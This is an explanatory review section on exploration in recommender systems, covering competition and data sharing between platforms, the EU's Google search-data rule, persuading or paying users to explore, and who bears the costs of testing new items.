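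A platform that has all the users can keep them even with a poor algorithm. In the example with 100 users, a user who moved to the empty rival would be its only source of data and would lose at least 100 units of reward. She therefore stays with any platform on which she loses less than that, even though she would lose only 10 under the best algorithm for the group.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, if platforms have a wide enough choice of algorithms, every quality level between the two benchmarks can occur in some equilibrium. Users in the example could each lose anywhere from 10 to 100 units. They can't lose more than 100, because the empty platform could then attract them with the best algorithm for a lone user.

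Which equilibrium occurs depends on things outside the model, such as the platforms' other motives and the order in which they enter. A platform that cares about its reputation might choose a good algorithm even though it could keep its users with a worse one. A platform that earns money from promoting certain items might choose the worse one. If one platform opens first and attracts everyone, a newcomer can't win them unless it could serve a lone user better than the first platform serves all of them. The first platform can therefore settle at the bottom of the range, and any data it has collected before the newcomer arrives protects it further.

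The guarantee that users get at least the lower benchmark assumes that they choose their platform with certainty. If both platforms used the same algorithm and each user picked one by tossing a coin, the data would be split between them. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that users could then do much worse than a lone user would with the best algorithm.

These results show that a platform can be under no pressure to explore well even when its users are patient and understand its algorithm. They also apply beyond exploration, because a platform with a captive audience could explore too little or too much, or could recommend things that users don't like.

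### Shared data lets users avoid their share of the testing

If both platforms learn from the reactions of all users, a user who switches platforms no longer loses access to other people's data, so a platform with an inferior algorithm can't keep its users. But the platforms also can't get users to accept recommendations that mainly help other people.

The ten podcast listeners illustrate this. If they acted as a group, they would all try the new show every day and lose 1.2 episodes each. Suppose both platforms use an algorithm that makes the listeners do this. If one platform switches to recommending only the established show, a listener who moves there loses only 1.0 episodes, because she still benefits from the other nine listeners' trials. Each listener therefore has a reason to switch, and the platform that explores for the good of the group can't keep its users.

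Only one algorithm is safe from this kind of rival when both platforms use it. It recommends the new show a third of the time. Each listener then loses 3.0 episodes, and none can gain by moving to a platform that explores more or less.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove the general result by treating each user as a player in Bolton and Harris's game. When platforms share data, a user who chooses a platform is in effect choosing how much to explore, given what everyone else does. So two platforms with the same algorithm are in equilibrium exactly when players who all follow that algorithm would be. Players in that game free-ride on each other's exploration, so the algorithm that is best for the group is not an equilibrium.

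Jagadeesan and colleagues apply this to two versions of the risky-safe problem. In both, only one quality level is possible when the platforms use the same algorithm, and it is strictly below the best for the group. It is strictly above the best for a lone user if users don't discount the future, and at least equal to it if they do. Their results don't prove that shared data must fall short of the group's best in every bandit problem.

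In this model, the platforms explore too little because each user prefers an algorithm that leaves the testing to others, and competition forces the platforms to offer it. Li and colleagues see a similarity with their own A/B tests, in which a greedy algorithm benefits from data that an exploring one gave up short-term performance to collect. In those tests, however, nobody chooses to free-ride.

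### Does data sharing help?

Regulators often consider data sharing as a remedy for platform dominance because it removes the advantage of having more users. In this model, whether sharing helps depends on what would happen without it.

With separate data, each of the ten podcast listeners could lose anywhere from 1.2 to 12 episodes. With shared data, each loses 3.0. When data is separate, users who leave the dominant platform give up the benefit of other people's data, so the platform can keep them even if it serves them badly or asks them to help one another. Sharing removes this lock-in. It therefore helps users if the dominant platform would otherwise have served them almost as badly as if they were alone. It hurts them if the platform would have used the best algorithm for the group, which it can do only while users are locked in.

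Jagadeesan and colleagues make this comparison only for users who don't discount the future and who face one risky and one safe option. They conclude that sharing data is worse for users than keeping it separate and steering the market towards its best equilibrium, but they don't describe how to steer it. A regulator can order a company to share data, but would find it much harder to check that the company was exploring as much as its users would collectively want. Sharing also makes the result more predictable, because it leaves one quality level instead of a wide range. A regulator that expected the dominant platform to exploit its position could therefore reasonably choose sharing, even though a better result is possible in theory.

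The comparison assumes that users never switch platforms. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that this doesn't matter when data is shared, as long as platforms can mix algorithms. They leave the question open for separate data, partly because it isn't clear what a user who switches would know about each platform. Switching could bring free-riding back even without shared data. A listener could use a greedy platform while other people test new shows on its rival, then move to the rival once it has learned which shows are good.

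Other people's data is as useful to a user as her own if they all have the same tastes. When tastes differ, she gains less from pooled data and has more reason to test things herself. Free-riding, like competition for one-time visitors, should therefore discourage testing new items more than it discourages testing one user's tastes.

The model also requires users to know how much each platform explores. In a real feed, a user would have trouble telling a test from an ordinary poor recommendation. If she doesn't notice the exploration, she won't leave because of it, and a platform that shares its data can explore more than the theory predicts. The algorithms in the model depend only on the platforms' current information, which excludes agreements in which each platform explores only as long as the other does.

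Companies may have a stronger reason to free-ride than their users do, because they can measure the engagement they lose by testing new items. If a rival can use the results without that loss, each company has an incentive to wait for the other's data. This argument goes beyond Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, in which platforms care only about the number of users and lose nothing directly by exploring.

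### The European rule on search data

The European Union is about to try large-scale data sharing in web search. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymized search data with eligible search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must do this, and adopted its final decision on July 16. The Commission says in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) that it wants rivals to have data that only Google can collect at scale.

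The shared data covers rankings, queries, clicks and views. *Europe requires Google to share data* (Davison, 2026) reports that Google has about 89% of European search traffic and that the decision takes effect in January 2027. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), rivals will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. As the title indicates, Google wanted to leave out most unique queries. These are probably especially valuable to a small search engine, which sees few examples of any rare query.

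Unlike the firms in the theory, which pool their data, Google has to supply data to its rivals without getting theirs in return. A rival that explores can keep what it learns, while Google's discoveries will appear in the records it hands over. The rule could therefore reduce Google's incentive to explore by more than it reduces its rivals'. The effect may be small, because Google serves most European searches and would still get most of the benefit of better results. The price of the data could offset some of the loss, but only if the costs it covers include the clicks Google gives up when it tests an uncertain result.

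The records will also have the same gaps as Google's own data, so a rival that relied on them entirely could repeat Google's mistakes. To find good pages that Google never showed, it would have to test some itself, though the data could give it a much better starting point.

### Voluntary sharing between rivals

Companies might also share data without being legally required to. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models companies whose predictions improve as they get more data. A company with better predictions attracts a larger share of customers and sells to more of those it attracts. A company therefore gains from receiving data but loses customers if its rivals improve more than it does.

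Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a data-sharing contract that benefits every company always exists, unless one company already has all the data. One such contract improves every company's predictions by the same proportion, so none of them gains customers at another's expense.

Suppose one company has 300 records, another has 100, and a company with n records sells to a fraction n/(n + 100) of its visitors. The larger company then sells to 75% of its visitors and the smaller one to 50%. Under the contract, the larger company gets all 100 of its rival's records, which raises its rate to 80%. The smaller one gets only about 14 records, enough to raise its rate in the same proportion, to 53.3%. If there are no other companies in the market, both make 6.7% more profit.

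Customers of both companies get better recommendations, but the larger company keeps its lead. A voluntary contract like this would therefore be of little use to a regulator who wanted small rivals to catch up. The contract also gives companies no reason to understate how much data they have. In tests with data from a hotel recommendation system, sharing was most valuable when the prediction task was hard or the companies had similar amounts of data.

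In the model, every record is a random draw from the same population, whichever company collected it. But a recommender's records depend on what it showed, so 100 views of little-known hotels could be worth more to a rival than 100 more views of a popular one. The model also assumes that the companies already have their data when they sign the contract. If they instead agreed to share the data they would collect next year, and the contract counted only the number of records, each could fill its quota with safe recommendations and leave the riskier tests to the other.

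## When users decide for themselves: persuading or paying them to explore

On many services, such as restaurant guides, online shops and map apps, users can avoid exploration by ignoring recommendations, without leaving the platform. If users see all past results and each chooses the option that currently looks best, they behave as a group like a greedy algorithm, so even a patient platform may learn too little.

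Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, showed how a platform can get users to explore without paying them. The platform has seen earlier users' results and a new user hasn't, so she has a reason to follow its advice. If enough of its recommendations pass on useful information, the platform can mix in some that test an uncertain option, and following the advice is still her best choice. Researchers call the study of such methods incentivized exploration.

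### A guide to two restaurants

Suppose a guide covers two new restaurants, A and B. A meal at A is worth either 8 or 4 points to every diner, and a meal at B either 9 or 1, with equal probability in each case. The average is 6 for A and 5 for B. Each diner learns a restaurant's quality from one meal and reports it to the guide but not to other diners. Diners know these probabilities, the guide's policy and their place in the queue.

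The first diner chooses A, because the guide has no information yet. If the guide publishes her report, the second diner tries B when A was worth 4 and chooses A when it was worth 8. In the second case nobody ever tries B, although it has a 50% chance of being better.

Now suppose the guide keeps the report to itself and only names a restaurant. It sends the second diner to B whenever A is worth 4, and also one time in three when A is worth 8. A diner who hears "B" can work out that A is worth 4 with probability 3/4. She expects 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 8 = 5 points from A, the same as from B, so she has no reason to ignore the advice. If the guide recommended B any more often, she would go to A. The probability that the second diner tests B rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

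Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, gives the general formula. If A is worth h or l, with averages of a for A and b for B, the guide can recommend B to the second user with a probability of up to

(h − a) / (h − b).

If it published the first report, the probability would be (h − a) / (h − l), which is lower whenever b is above l.

The guide can test more with the third diner, because "B" may now mean that it has found B to be better. With probability 1/4, A is worth 4 and B is worth 9, so she gains 5 points by following the advice. With probability 1/12, A is worth 8 and the second diner found that B was worth 9, so she gains 1 point. Averaged over all cases, these gains come to 1.33 points. With probability 1/3, A is worth 8 and nobody has tried B yet. If the guide sends her to B in that case, she can expect to lose 3 points, which comes to 1 point averaged over all cases.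 The gain is larger than the loss, so she follows the advice even if the guide always tests B in this case. Everyone after her gets the better restaurant.

The table gives the average number of points under each policy.

| Diner | No advice | Guide publishes everything | Guide mixes in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 7.25 | 6.33 |
| Fourth and later | 6 | 7.25 | 7.5 |

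Compared with publishing everything, mixing in tests leaves the second and third diners worse off by about 1.4 points in total and each later diner better off by 0.25, so it is worthwhile if at least six more diners follow.

Kremer and colleagues prove that with two items of fixed quality, the number of users who may have to explore stays below a limit, however many users arrive. The worse the first item turns out to be, the earlier the platform asks someone to try the other. The limit exists because the total expected loss from exploring is limited, and each user who might be receiving informed advice will accept at least a fixed amount of that loss.

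The platform can explore more if users don't know their place in the queue. A diner who thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue wants the policy that is best for the average diner, which is also what the platform wants. Drivers are an intermediate case if they know only whether they are travelling before, during or after rush hour.

Sometimes persuasion is impossible. If A were worth either 8 or 5.5, diners would prefer it to B, which is worth 5 on average, even after a bad report on A. Every diner would know that all earlier diners had chosen A, so no recommendation could persuade her to try B.

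### Bayesian incentive compatibility

A recommendation policy is Bayesian incentive-compatible if following it always maximizes a user's expected reward, given her initial beliefs, the policy and the recommendation she receives. For every item i that the platform might recommend and every other item j,

E[reward of i | the platform recommends i] ≥ E[reward of j | the platform recommends i].

The expectations are based on the assumption that earlier users also followed their recommendations. Under these conditions, the platform gains nothing by adding explanations or data to its advice, because it could replace any messages that lead users to certain choices with recommendations to make those choices.

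Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, extended the approach to more than two items and made it learn faster when users' experiences of the same item vary. In that case, the regret bound for Kremer and colleagues' policy grows roughly as T^(2/3), because the policy fixes the amount of testing in advance. Mansour and colleagues adapt the tests to the results and achieve the √T rate of the best bandit algorithms. Their platform needs only a rough idea of what users believe, and users' beliefs can differ.

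They also showed how to turn any bandit algorithm into an incentive-compatible one. Slivkins describes a simple version for two items:

1. The platform recommends A, the item that users prefer at the start, until it has enough data that B could look better.
2. For each later user, it follows the bandit algorithm with a small probability ε.
3. Otherwise, it recommends the item that looks best on the data from the first stage and the algorithm's own choices.

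A user can't tell whether the algorithm chose her recommendation. She will follow it if

ε < F / (2F + a − b),

where F measures how much the early data can favour B. It is the probability that B looks better after the first stage, multiplied by its average expected lead in those cases. In the restaurant example, B looks better by 1 point half the time, so F is 0.5 and the algorithm can choose for up to 25% of users. If users were initially 99% sure that A was worth 8, F would be 0.01 and the limit would fall to about 0.3%.

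A platform whose users have strong opinions can therefore explore only very slowly. Mansour and colleagues show that this slowdown depends on users' beliefs, not on the number of users, but it can be arbitrarily large and may grow exponentially with the number of items.

Persuading users to explore is hardest at the start, when the platform has little data. As Sellke recounts in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, ordinary Thompson sampling becomes incentive-compatible once the platform has enough initial data, meaning that users will choose to follow its exploratory recommendations, provided that their beliefs about different items are independent. The platform still has to get the initial data in some other way.

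### Over-recommending a new film

*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) models a platform that learns gradually about one new product, such as a film. A good film is worth 1 to each viewer and a bad one 0, and watching takes time or money worth c. Viewers initially think the film is good with probability p₀. If p₀ is below c, nobody watches without a recommendation.

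The platform may receive news that proves the film is good. The news arrives faster when more people watch the film, but it can also come from the platform's own research or from devoted fans. Once it arrives, the platform recommends the film to everyone. Until then, the platform can over-recommend the film by suggesting it to a randomly chosen share of users, who can't tell whether the news has arrived. Che and Hörner call these early recommendations "spam".

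Let p be the platform's belief that the film is good if no news has arrived. It falls over time, as it did for the new drug in the earlier example. The largest share of users to whom the platform can over-recommend the film is

(1 − c)(p₀ − p) / [(1 − p₀)(c − p)].

At release, p equals p₀. The share is zero because viewers know the platform can't have learned anything yet. The share then rises because viewers think it increasingly likely that a recommendation reflects good news. The platform stops testing when p reaches a cutoff at which a further test is no longer worthwhile.

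Che and Hörner plot one case in which c is 2/3, p₀ is 1/2 and the cutoff is 35%. One unit of time is the average time it would take to learn that a good film is good if everyone watched it. The share rises from zero to about 10% after half a unit, 20% after one unit and 31% after 1.8 units, when it drops back to zero.

If the platform could choose what people watch, the social optimum would be for everyone to watch at first, and the platform's belief about a film without good news would reach 35% after 0.6 units of time. Under full transparency, nobody would watch until good news arrived, and the platform would need 3 units to learn as much from its other sources. Over-recommending takes 1.8 units, so it is faster than full transparency but slower than the social optimum.

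If p₀ is above c, the platform can achieve the social optimum by recommending the film to everyone until its belief reaches the cutoff. Full transparency still does not achieve it, because viewers would stop watching as soon as the belief dropped below c.

When viewers are sceptical, persuasion works only if the platform has a source of information other than user feedback. Without one, it couldn't learn that something was good before anyone had watched it, so viewers would have no reason to believe its first recommendation. Che and Hörner give the example of the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs by about 450 attributes. Such research directly improves recommendations and also makes users more willing to try a song that the service is unsure about.

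Their earlier working paper, *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (2015), shows how free-riding weakens persuasion. If users can wait and see what others find out, the platform has to make its early recommendations more reliable, so it cannot over-recommend as much. Public recommendations, such as star ratings, are also less effective than private ones. A user who can see that the platform recommended the film only to some people will infer that no good news has arrived. The platform can still start recommending the film to everyone at a random time, but learning is slower on average.

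### Paying users to explore

A platform can also pay people to try something. In the restaurant example, a discount worth 1 point would persuade the second diner to try B whatever the first diner reported, and everyone from the third diner on would get the better restaurant. Kremer and colleagues recommend spending any budget for such discounts on the second user, because an early test benefits the most people.

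Mansour and colleagues describe a model by Frazier and colleagues (2014) in which the platform has no information advantage and relies entirely on payments. In *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments*, Agrawal and Tulabandhula (2020) attach a random discount or surcharge to each item. Users then choose as if their tastes varied more than they do, which helps the platform learn, just as natural differences between users can help a greedy algorithm. Regret and total payments both grow roughly as the square root of the number of users, so the average payment per user shrinks towards zero. In their simulations, a greedy platform without payments also did well on real data, which is a reason for not paying, although it did consistently worse on some artificial datasets.

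Online retailers and booking sites offer some rewards for exploring. Che and Hörner mention free products for selected Amazon reviewers and restaurant discounts for diners who write reviews. But they note that payments are rare for films, music and news, where a platform can't easily check that someone watched, listened or read. Mansour and colleagues warn that discounts attract people who care most about price, whose reactions may be a poor guide to what others would like.

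### Showing selected reviews

Many people want to see evidence before they follow advice. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, propose showing each user some past reviews instead of a recommendation. The platform decides in advance whose reviews each user will see, so it can't pick the ones that favour a particular item.

The simplest version divides some early users into focus groups. Each user in a group sees only that group's earlier reviews. By chance, some groups settle on one item and some on another, so together they test both. Later users see the reviews from all the groups. In the earlier example of two clips, a greedy platform ended up with the worse one a little over a third of the time. If ten independent groups each behaved like that platform, all ten would end up with the worse clip less than once in 10,000 times.

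This version learns slowly because the amount of testing doesn't depend on the results. Immorlica and colleagues therefore add intermediate users who see the reviews from several groups, but not all. If those reviews show a clear winner, these users choose it. If the items look close, chance differences in the reviews lead some of these users to test each item further. With enough levels of intermediate users, regret grows at the best possible rate for a fixed number of items.

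Users need much less sophistication here than in the other models. They only have to choose roughly according to the average ratings they see, without working out why the platform recommended something. An outsider could also more easily check that the platform had kept to its rule. But the method depends on users not seeing many of the hidden reviews elsewhere, which is hard to ensure for a restaurant with reviews on several sites.

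### Using limited attention

*Misalignment, Learning, and Ranking* (Agarwal, Niazadeh and Patil, 2024) uses the fact that people rarely read a whole list. In its model, a user looks at the first few items and chooses the one she likes best. The platform knows what users like but has to learn which items serve its long-term goal. For example, a fitness app might want to learn which workouts improve health, while its users prefer easy ones. It can list a hard workout first and move the easy ones further down, so that users who look only at the top try the hard one.

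When each item's average benefit is fixed, the platform's regret grows only logarithmically, even if it doesn't know how far down each user will look. The platform doesn't need to pay users, and they don't need to understand its policy. But the method is also less about helping users get what they want, because the platform defines the goal and relies on users overlooking options they would prefer.

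### Whether users would follow the advice

The persuasion models require users to trust the platform's promise to limit its tests. In the restaurant example, if A is worth 8 and many diners are still to come, the guide has an incentive to send the second diner to B every time instead of one time in three. She can't check whether it does. If she suspected that it did, a recommendation of B would give her no information, and she would choose A.

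Che and Hörner suggest that a platform can build a reputation by recommending only a limited number of titles, since users may ignore a platform that recommends too many. A large platform with many repeat users has more reason to protect its reputation than a new one does. But users may struggle to judge a platform's record if they can't tell whether a bad recommendation was a test or an honest mistake.

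The models also require users to reason correctly about why they received a recommendation. *For the 'Greater Good'* (Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol, 2024) tested something similar in an online experiment with 2,600 people. Participants in groups of four chose between two options, each with room for two people. They knew what one option was worth to them but only the odds for the other. Some received a computer's recommendation, which they knew was designed to maximize the group's total payoff.

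About 71.5% chose the recommended option. Even when following the advice was best for both the individual and the group, fewer people followed it than the theory predicts. When the advice was against their own interest, 38% still followed it, largely because they had misunderstood the task. The groups did no better with recommendations than when everyone simply learned their own payoffs.

This is only indirect evidence about recommender systems, because participants could not learn from earlier users and the recommendations were not used to test anything. It still suggests that a platform can't assume people will follow a calculated policy as intended. Users who follow advice blindly make exploration easier, but then only the platform's restraint limits how often it tests things on them.

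### Is it honest?

Suppose the first diner found that A was worth 8. The guide still sends the second diner to B one time in three, without telling her why, and she then gets 5 points on average instead of 8. In a 2018 interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, *Do you trust recommendations?*, Hörner said that users may realize a service is treating them as "guinea pigs" and start to doubt all its advice.

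Mansour and colleagues defend incentive-compatible exploration as fair to each user. She can always ignore the advice and choose the item that looked best at the start, so the policy doesn't lower her expected reward. In the restaurant example, the second diner gets 6 points on average, the same as without a guide. Following the advice is also her best choice given everything she knows, including that it may be a test.

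This defence compares her with someone who has no information. The guide could have raised her average to 6.5 by telling her what it knew about A. Following the advice is her best choice only because the guide withholds what it knows. The guarantee also holds only on average, over everything the first diner might have reported, so it doesn't protect her when the guide already knows that A is excellent.

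The defence is stronger for people who use a platform often. Che and Hörner argue in their working paper that someone who tests one product for others can gain more from what others have learned about other products. In the restaurant example, a diner who was second in one queue and fourth or later in two others would average 7 points per meal, the same as if the guide published everything. If she were fourth or later in any more queues, her average would be higher than that.

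Mansour and colleagues compare their approach to medical trials. Patients must receive some information before they consent, but researchers usually don't reveal interim results, because doing so could bias the trial. A platform could likewise announce that some of its recommendations are tests without saying which ones. In the theory, users already know the policy, so the announcement wouldn't reduce exploration. If real users would object to the announcement, the platform can hardly claim that they have accepted the tests.

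Hörner argued that companies should try to pay people who receive poor recommendations for the benefit of others. This would work well for a cheap, disappointing meal, but Mansour and colleagues point out that money doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome in a medical trial.

### What a short-sighted platform would do

All these methods help a platform that wants to explore when its users don't. A myopic platform doesn't want to explore, so it wouldn't use them. In the restaurant example, it would never send anyone to B after learning that A was worth 8, because that diner's expected score would fall from 8 to 5. Its recommendations would lead to the same choices as publishing everything.

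Che and Hörner's model shows how the incentive fades as the platform becomes less patient. The platform stops over-recommending a film when its belief falls to

c × [1 − (1 − c) / (ρ + 1 − c + r/λ)],

where r is its discount rate, λ is how fast viewing produces news and ρ is the strength of its other sources of information. As r rises, this cutoff approaches c, the belief at which viewers would watch without being persuaded. In the case described earlier, r is 0.1. If it were above 0.6, the cutoff would exceed the initial belief of 50% and the platform would never over-recommend the film.

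A platform can also recommend items too often for reasons unrelated to learning. Che and Hörner acknowledge that a service funded by advertising may recommend too much, and a shop could use Mansour and colleagues' method equally well to promote its more expensive products. Frequent recommendations of an unproven item therefore don't by themselves show that a platform is exploring for its users' benefit. It helps to check whether the platform stops recommending the item after poor results, as it would in Che and Hörner's model.

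## When more exploration helps users and when it hurts them

The users who receive exploratory recommendations are often not the ones who benefit from what the platform learns. Whether more exploration helps users therefore depends on which users are considered, over what period, and how much weight later benefits get.

### Choosing a standard of welfare

In the earlier example, viewers finish a cooking clip 40% of the time, and a new woodworking clip has an expected finish rate of 31%. Suppose 10,100 people each visit once. A greedy platform shows all of them the cooking clip, which is the best choice for each visitor given what the platform knows when she arrives. If the platform instead tests the woodworking clip on the first 100, the other 10,000 finish their clips 45.5% of the time on average, so visitors as a group do better than under the greedy policy.

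Like the diners in the restaurant example, a visitor who didn't know her place in the queue would prefer the test, because it raises her expected finish rate from 40% to 45.3%. This is an argument for adding up everyone's rewards, but it is less persuasive to a visitor who knows she is number 50.

Whether more exploration benefits users overall also depends on the choice of discount rate. A company discounts future revenue because its investors could earn a return elsewhere, but that doesn't justify giving next month's viewers less weight than today's. Better reasons to discount a future benefit are that the clip may go out of date or the service may close. A viewer's impatience can justify giving less weight to her own later recommendations than to her current ones, but not giving less weight to other viewers because they arrive later.

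A reasonable standard is to add up the value all users get for as long as the findings remain useful, applying each person's discount rate only to her own recommendations. This total can be high even when a few people lose a lot, so it is also necessary to look at who bears the losses.

### A patient monopoly and an impatient user

In the monopoly model of *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, a forward-looking algorithm can leave an impatient user worse off than a myopic algorithm would. Suppose again that she likes her preferred niche type 80% of the time, the other type 20% of the time and mass-market content 70% of the time. The monopoly has a discount rate of 0.6 and is 75% sure that she prefers woodworking to gardening.

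A myopic monopoly would then show her only mass-market content, while a forward-looking one would start with woodworking and stop showing it if its belief fell to 58%.

The table applies the paper's formulas to users with different discount rates. The last column shows the average share of recommendations a user likes under the forward-looking algorithm, with later recommendations discounted at her own rate. Under the myopic algorithm, the share is always 70%.

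| User's discount rate | Weight on a reward one recommendation away | Share she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 100% | 74.0% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 71.7% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 68.6% |
| Extremely high | 0% | 65.0% |

The same algorithm therefore helps a patient user and hurts one with a discount rate above about 1.5. A user with a rate of 3 would want the platform to give up on woodworking at 73%, but even that would raise her share only from 70.0% to 70.1%.

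A more patient monopoly tests for longer and harms more people. At a discount rate of 0.35, the next recommendation matters about 70% as much as the current one. If the monopoly's rate is below about 0.35, it never falls back on mass-market content, and this user is worse off if her own rate is above about 0.7. If the monopoly starts with no information about which niche type she prefers, she is worse off if her rate is above about 0.35.

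A constant chance of leaving has the same effect as impatience, so the limit of 0.35 also applies to a perfectly patient person who expects to see only about three more recommendations. A patient monopoly therefore poses the greatest risk to people who will use it only a few more times.

Cao and colleagues' formulas imply that the upgrade hurts sufficiently impatient users only if the platform's starting belief is below the myopic cutoff of 83%, although they state that it hurts all such users. If the belief starts at 88%, both algorithms begin with woodworking and differ only once the belief has fallen to 83%. At that point, woodworking and mass-market content are equally good on average, and the forward-looking algorithm can still drop woodworking later if the user keeps disliking it. The upgrade therefore never lowers her expected enjoyment in this case, however impatient she is.

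### Who bears the cost

When a platform tests new items, the users who see them first bear any harm. This may even out for frequent users, but a platform that tries to minimize total loss may repeatedly test items on the same people.

Baek and Farias (2021) prove in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that policies with the lowest regret divide the losses from exploration between groups in the least fair way. Suppose one group of viewers has plenty of good clips in its language and finishes 60% of them, while another has few and finishes 40%. Both would finish a new clip 30% of the time on average. Over a hundred tests, the first group would lose 30 finished views and the second would lose 10. The policy with the lowest regret therefore runs all the tests on the second group, which already gets worse service.

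Splitting the tests equally would lose 20 finished views. Baek and Farias derive policies that share the losses from exploration fairly among groups, and find that the additional loss is small. They illustrate these policies with doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with patients grouped by race and age.

One group's presence can also change what the platform tests on another group. Raghavan and colleagues give an example with two bridges to the same destination. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. In the minority, one in twenty drivers can use either bridge, and the rest can use only the bottom one.

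A UCB rule favours the option with less data. If it serves everyone, it has far more data on the top bridge, so it sends the drivers who can use either bridge over the bottom one. If it serves only the minority, it has more data on the bottom bridge, so it sends the same drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts these drivers if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster.

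No algorithm can always achieve the better of these two outcomes, because the two cases are too hard to tell apart. In the proof, the difference in reward between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers grows. With a million drivers, it is 0.001 units per trip, and only about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so together they lose at most 2.5 units. The example proves that more data can make a group worse off, but not that the harm is large. Raghavan and colleagues also show that the harm almost disappears under a greedy algorithm when users are diverse enough.

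### Users who leave

Exploration can drive viewers away by showing them bad recommendations, but viewers also leave when they get poor recommendations because the platform never tested anything better. In the woodworking example, the test causes about 9 more abandoned clips among the first 100 viewers and prevents an average of 545 among the next 10,000. If one abandoned clip in a hundred makes someone leave for good, the test drives away 0.09 viewers on average and keeps 5.45. The first viewers would have to be about 60 times as likely as later viewers to leave over a bad clip for the test to lose as many viewers as it keeps.

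New users may be more easily put off than regular ones, so a platform has a reason to test new items on people who already trust it. Losing a user is more serious when the platform is testing that person's own tastes, because if she leaves, nobody benefits from what it learned.

When a user leaves, the platform loses everything it would have earned from her, while she loses only the difference between its service and whatever she does instead, which may be small if a rival is nearly as good. Fear of losing users can therefore make a platform explore less than its users would want.

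### How much novelty people tolerate

People often prefer what they know. In *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), users in every experimental group were more likely to click on articles that repeated familiar information and covered a narrower range of subjects. A platform loses some of these clicks when it shows people something else, but clicks don't measure whether the users would later have been glad of the variety.

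In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) tried to find the point at which more novelty stops helping users. They used a million film ratings from 6,040 people on MovieLens and 19 million plays by 1,000 people on the music site Last.fm. They generated lists for these users with four standard recommenders and grouped the lists by how widely they ranged across types of content. They judged a list's usefulness mainly by whether it contained the next item the person chose.

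On Last.fm, one recommender's lists became steadily less useful as variety increased, while another's improved at first and then levelled off. On MovieLens, usefulness changed less with variety. For many users on both sites, the lists stopped improving at low levels of variety, and on MovieLens this tended to happen earlier for people with short histories than for those with long ones.

This is weak evidence about tolerance. The users in the data never saw these lists, so a surprising film that someone would have loved counts as a miss if she chose something else. The method also sets a user's limit at the first level of variety where usefulness fails to rise. Even if usefulness varied at random, about half of users would reach that limit at the first step, and the share would be higher among users whose histories are so short that neither level contains a hit.

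A live experiment found more favourable results for novelty. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) tested a system that favours videos on subjects a person knows something about, but not too much. For example, a documentary on Japanese joinery might make a woodworking fan curious but leave someone who has never watched a craft video indifferent. The experiment covered 516,201 users of a large Asian video platform for a month in 2021. Compared with the existing system, the new one raised the click rate by 2.75 percentage points and the share of videos that people finished by 1.97 points.

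The effect on clicks was 11.5 points higher for people under 30 than for those who gave no age, and 13.8 points lower for people over 60. These are differences between groups, so older people didn't necessarily click less than they would have otherwise. The effect was also larger for people with long viewing histories.

This result suggests a way to make exploration less of a burden on users, although the gain in clicks doesn't prove that users were better off, and the system didn't choose videos in order to learn about them. A platform could pick the items it is uncertain about, then show each one to the people most likely to be curious about it. This would help least with new users, who have short histories and whom the platform has the most to learn about.

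### Letting users set the level

Since users' tolerance for exploration differs so much, a platform could let people choose how adventurous their recommendations are. Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, proposes a film recommender that has such a control and sorts films into clusters by their descriptions. When a user turns exploration on, the recommender by default takes about two thirds of her list from outside the three clusters she has watched most.

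Bianchi tested the system on 300 users simulated by a language model. The model was given each user's viewing history and chose between a list with exploration and one without. With histories of 50 films, it chose the exploratory list for 72.7% of users when the lists had five films and 60.8% when they had ten. With histories of ten films, the figures were 48.3% and 37.7%.

These percentages are weak evidence about real viewers, because the language model was mostly choosing between two poor lists. At most 3% of the system's lists, with or without exploration, contained a film that the person behind the simulated history had rated highly, compared with between 65% and 80% for ordinary collaborative filtering.

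Letting users control how much the platform explores works well for learning a person's own tastes, because the person who puts up with the tests also benefits from them. It also lets impatient users avoid the excessive testing that occurs in the monopoly model. It works less well for testing new items, because each user would consider only their own benefit and could leave the testing to others. A platform could let users control how far their feed strays from their usual interests and separately spread a small number of new-item tests across all users.

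### Tastes that change

Exploration can reveal tastes that people already have, but the exposure can also create new ones. Knight (2026), in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, summarizes a model published that year in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, in which people enjoy a style more as they get used to it and less once they have heard too much of it.

Suppose a listener gives hip-hop 3 points out of 10 the first time she hears it and one point more each time until it reaches 8. Her usual music always gets a 6. Hip-hop scores higher from the fifth play on, but its total score doesn't pull ahead until the eighth. A test that stops before then will reject it. Testing it on more people doesn't help, because playing it once to each of a million listeners would only measure the first impression very precisely.

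Knight describes two ways a platform can go wrong. It may understand how familiarity works but evaluate music over weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed measure of quality and overlook the effect of its own past recommendations. It can then predict engagement accurately and still serve listeners badly, because it never tries the alternatives that would reveal its mistake.

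Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that the second kind of platform eventually stops exploring. It may also alternate between a good item it has recommended too often and a poor one, without discovering that users would enjoy the good one again after a break from it. Knight checked the mathematical results with 1,000 simulated runs.

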